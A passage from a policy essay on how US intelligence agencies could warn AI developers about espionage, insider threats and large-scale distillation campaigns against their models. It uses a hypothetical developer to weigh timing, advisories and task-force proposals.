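OpenAI already had some useful clues. Its cameras had recorded him near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to enter it. He had also used a workplace software tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. Together these clues were more useful than a general warning that foreign services target AI companies. Each was innocent on its own, though, and a company could not investigate everyone who looks up a meeting room.

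This may be why developers have spent heavily on their own precautions. According to Constantin, who cites the Financial Times, OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Meta keeps its main AI lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Such barriers work against spies no agency knows about. They also make a warning easier to act on, because a company with detailed access records can check a suspect's movements in an afternoon.

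A government warning would be most useful when the evidence is entirely outside the company. If a foreign service boasts in an intercepted message that it has recruited an engineer who guards Pellam's weights, Pellam may have no other way to find out. The warning would have to name him, and the agency that intercepted the message would fear that firing him suddenly would reveal its source. Pellam's head of security could instead move him to another project during a general reorganization, but she would need to know who he was.

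### Imitating a model with millions of questions

The distillation attacks that the June memorandum mentions let a competitor copy much of what a model does without stealing its weights. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had faced such attacks. According to Lawfare, a website about national security law, Anthropic blamed Chinese labs for 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

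That averages about 670 exchanges per account at Anthropic, which a keen customer could easily reach in a few weeks. The pattern is visible only when someone looks at many accounts together.

In a public memo to federal agencies on April 23, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) described the memo as the first major US response to the companies' complaints. It told agencies to share intelligence about these campaigns with developers, but it was a non-binding policy statement, according to The Next Web, a technology news site.

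The detailed warning came on September 8, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory. It named six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) and said their activity had begun by late 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity, which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered it. No court has tested their judgment.

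This advisory is a confirmed government warning to AI developers, and a fairly good one. Anyone can read it without a clearance. It describes how the companies hid behind resellers, which it calls "transfer stations," and bought premium subscriptions in bulk. It advises developers to look for accounts that use far more than their subscriptions suggest, and to make subtle changes to answers that seem to be feeding a rival's training. It also lists which American models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

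The advisory came at least 20 months after the campaigns began, more than six months after the developers' own announcements, and 138 days after the White House told agencies to share what they knew. A developer that first learned of the campaigns from the advisory would already have lost most of what it could have protected. The agencies may have shared parts of it privately much earlier. They may also have needed the developers' records to write it, in which case the developers were the government's main source.

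Release rules cannot explain much of a delay this long. Suppose a rival takes 10 million answers from Pellam at a steady rate over 600 days. If Pellam learns enough to stop it on day 400, the rival doesn't get the last third of those answers. Waiting seven more days for an agency to approve the wording would let the rival take about 117,000 more answers, a little over 1 percent of the total. Waiting six months for somebody to start writing would let it take another 3 million, or 30 percent.

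Stopping the copying once would not be enough, because the rival could open new accounts the next day. Pellam would need fresh information every week or so, and some of the most useful would come from other developers. A reseller that Google has just blocked may be sending the same questions to Claude. The September advisory urged developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see, so they were presumably not doing this well enough under existing arrangements. A late warning would also help Pellam protect its next model, which the rival would want to copy too.

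A long effort to steal the weights themselves would be harder to notice. The companies and agencies have not reported stolen weights in any of the public cases. The nearest comparison is Volt Typhoon, where the CRISP monitoring program gave electricity companies a seven-month head start. An AI developer could do a great deal with that much warning, but AI developers do not appear to have an equivalent program. The NSA offers defense contractors related services, including threat intelligence and tests of their defenses, so a developer with a suitable military contract may have some of the same help.

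For such a campaign, Pellam would need different kinds of warning at different times. Mitch and colleagues divide threat information into strategic information, which describes long-term trends and helps executives decide what to spend; operational information, which describes a particular campaign; and tactical information, such as a malicious internet address, which helps a security team respond immediately. An agency that learns a foreign intelligence service has made American model weights a priority could warn Pellam's chief executive years before any break-in. Such strategic information might also be the easiest kind of secret to release, since it could have come from many sources.

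An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much tactical data, which companies can often get for themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives. This is one person's view from March 2025, but banks and utilities have also complained that they receive more indicators than they can use.

### What developers asked for in 2025

According to Mitch and colleagues, Anthropic asked the White House in March 2025 for expedited clearances for people in the AI industry, and for classified and unclassified channels that would allow "systematic collaboration between frontier AI companies and intelligence community agencies." The White House was collecting ideas for its AI action plan at the time, and OpenAI sent proposals of its own that month.

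Trump's action plan followed in July 2025 and called for an information sharing center for AI, like the ones that electricity companies and banks have. It also called for more intelligence collection on AI risks and more sharing of threat information with developers. Each part still needed an agency to carry it out.

Developers have since received some of what they wanted. The April 2026 memo and the September advisory gave them unclassified information about distillation. The partnerships that the June memorandum ordered could provide a classified channel. Besides threat intelligence, the White House listed shared security research, help protecting data centers, and joint exercises in which experts test an AI system by attacking it. The memorandum does not create a faster route to a clearance.

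The memorandum also instructs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize intelligence about foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness, which will help officials judge how good Chinese models are. Mitch and colleagues recommended something slightly different, which was to give threats to American AI developers a suitable rank in the framework that sets priorities for all US intelligence collection. The two overlap, since an agency that watches a Chinese AI company closely may notice it copying Claude. But the people who plan to steal Pellam's weights may work for a military hacking unit that builds no AI. If nobody has made that unit's interest in AI developers a priority, the collection delay could last indefinitely, and improvements at the other four stages would not help.

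Anthropic may still hear from the NSA despite its dispute with the Pentagon. Breaking Defense, a military news site, reports that the NSA already has one of the exceptions the memorandum allows. If so, the agency most likely to learn of a plot against Anthropic still has a reason to talk to the company.

CSET argues that national security agencies can already share threat intelligence with AI companies, without waiting for new laws or partnerships. When a report would reveal too much about a source, agencies can still share what they have learned from running their own secure facilities. This advice can be released much faster because it isn't based on an intercepted message. It would help Pellam defend against thieves the government has never heard of, but it would not identify which engineer to worry about.

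CSET also suggests using existing groups. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which exchanges unclassified information with companies, has run exercises on AI incidents. The Frontier Model Forum could act as a single point of contact, so an official with an urgent warning would not need to find the right person at each developer. That could save hours in delivering the warning, but a warning about a single developer should probably not go through an association of its competitors.

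Mitch and colleagues want one federal agency to deal with AI developers, because industry finds the number of government contacts confusing. They think CISA or the NSA might suit intelligence work better than the Commerce Department's testing center. The June memorandum only asks agencies to coordinate "when practicable," and it divides the partnerships among four agency heads.

The most useful proposal may be a two-step exchange. The intelligence agencies would write an unclassified warning about, say, a phishing campaign against AI developers, and the lead agency would send it to all of them. Each developer would search its systems and report back, even if it found nothing. The lead agency would then combine the replies without naming anyone, send them to the intelligence agencies, and give more detail to the developers that had found something.

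The government would not need to know in advance which developer the hackers had targeted, because the victim would identify itself. The agency would also have to trust only one or two companies with its more sensitive details. If each step took two days, Pellam could have the detailed version in about ten days. That is far too slow to deal with a stolen password but fast enough for most longer campaigns. The exchange would fail against an attack that had not started, because every developer would search and find nothing, as Corvane did.

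Mitch and colleagues are not very hopeful about such voluntary cooperation. They compare it with three stricter systems, where the government enforces security standards, makes them a condition of federal business, or leaves an industry body to certify developers. They rate self-regulation with intelligence sharing low on both security and likely compliance, but best at avoiding burdens on the industry. These ratings are their own judgments, informed by interviews and case studies of other industries. The ratings seem reasonable, because a developer with weak defenses may have nobody who can act on even a perfect warning.

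They also caution that more information can make security worse if it buries the few items that matter. In a 2019 survey they cite, only 15 to 18 percent of organizations that used threat intelligence called a government program their primary source. AI developers may need government sources more, since few commercial vendors can tell them what a foreign intelligence service is planning.

Congress has concentrated more on punishment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill on April 22 that would require the government to assess distillation attacks, publish a list of those responsible and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Sanctions might discourage the next campaign, and the assessments could produce material worth sharing, but the bill's main measures would come after an attack.

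### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump created a task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred name for the technology, and put Clayton in charge. It first met on October 15. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, it set up three committees:

- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, leads the one on reporting and response.
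- Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, leads the one on critical infrastructure.
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, leads the one on law enforcement and responsibility.

Michael's committee comes closest to addressing this problem, but its work concerns warnings from companies to the government. That work includes developing ways for AI developers to give officials "early warnings" of breaches, hacks and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The task force's charter also proposes studying whether the law should require developers to report such incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which relies on media reports because the White House has published few details.

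Anthropic, OpenAI and Google noticed attacks on their own systems, and agencies cannot warn other developers about an attack nobody has reported. Developers also see how foreign governments use their models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Iran had used its models to track US Navy ships, according to Frudd of The Epoch Times.

The government may take companies' reports and tell them nothing in return, a failing that McFeely admitted at the FBI in 2013. If Pellam reports a suspicious login and hears nothing for three months, its lawyers will probably advise it to report as little as the rules allow. A reasonable rule would require the government, in return for a report, to tell the company within a week whether it recognized the attackers, even if the answer were often no.

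Clayton could also shorten the release stage for warnings to AI developers. His office writes the rules for tearlines, which include faster procedures for terrorism, and he would not need a new law to extend those procedures to plots against AI developers.

Nothing published about the task force's first meeting suggests that it has discussed whether an intelligence warning could reach an AI developer in time. It has 120 days to report to Trump, so the report would be due in mid-February 2027 if the count began with that meeting. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the task force has no lasting strategy backed by Congress. A procedure that exists only because one director wanted it could disappear when he leaves.
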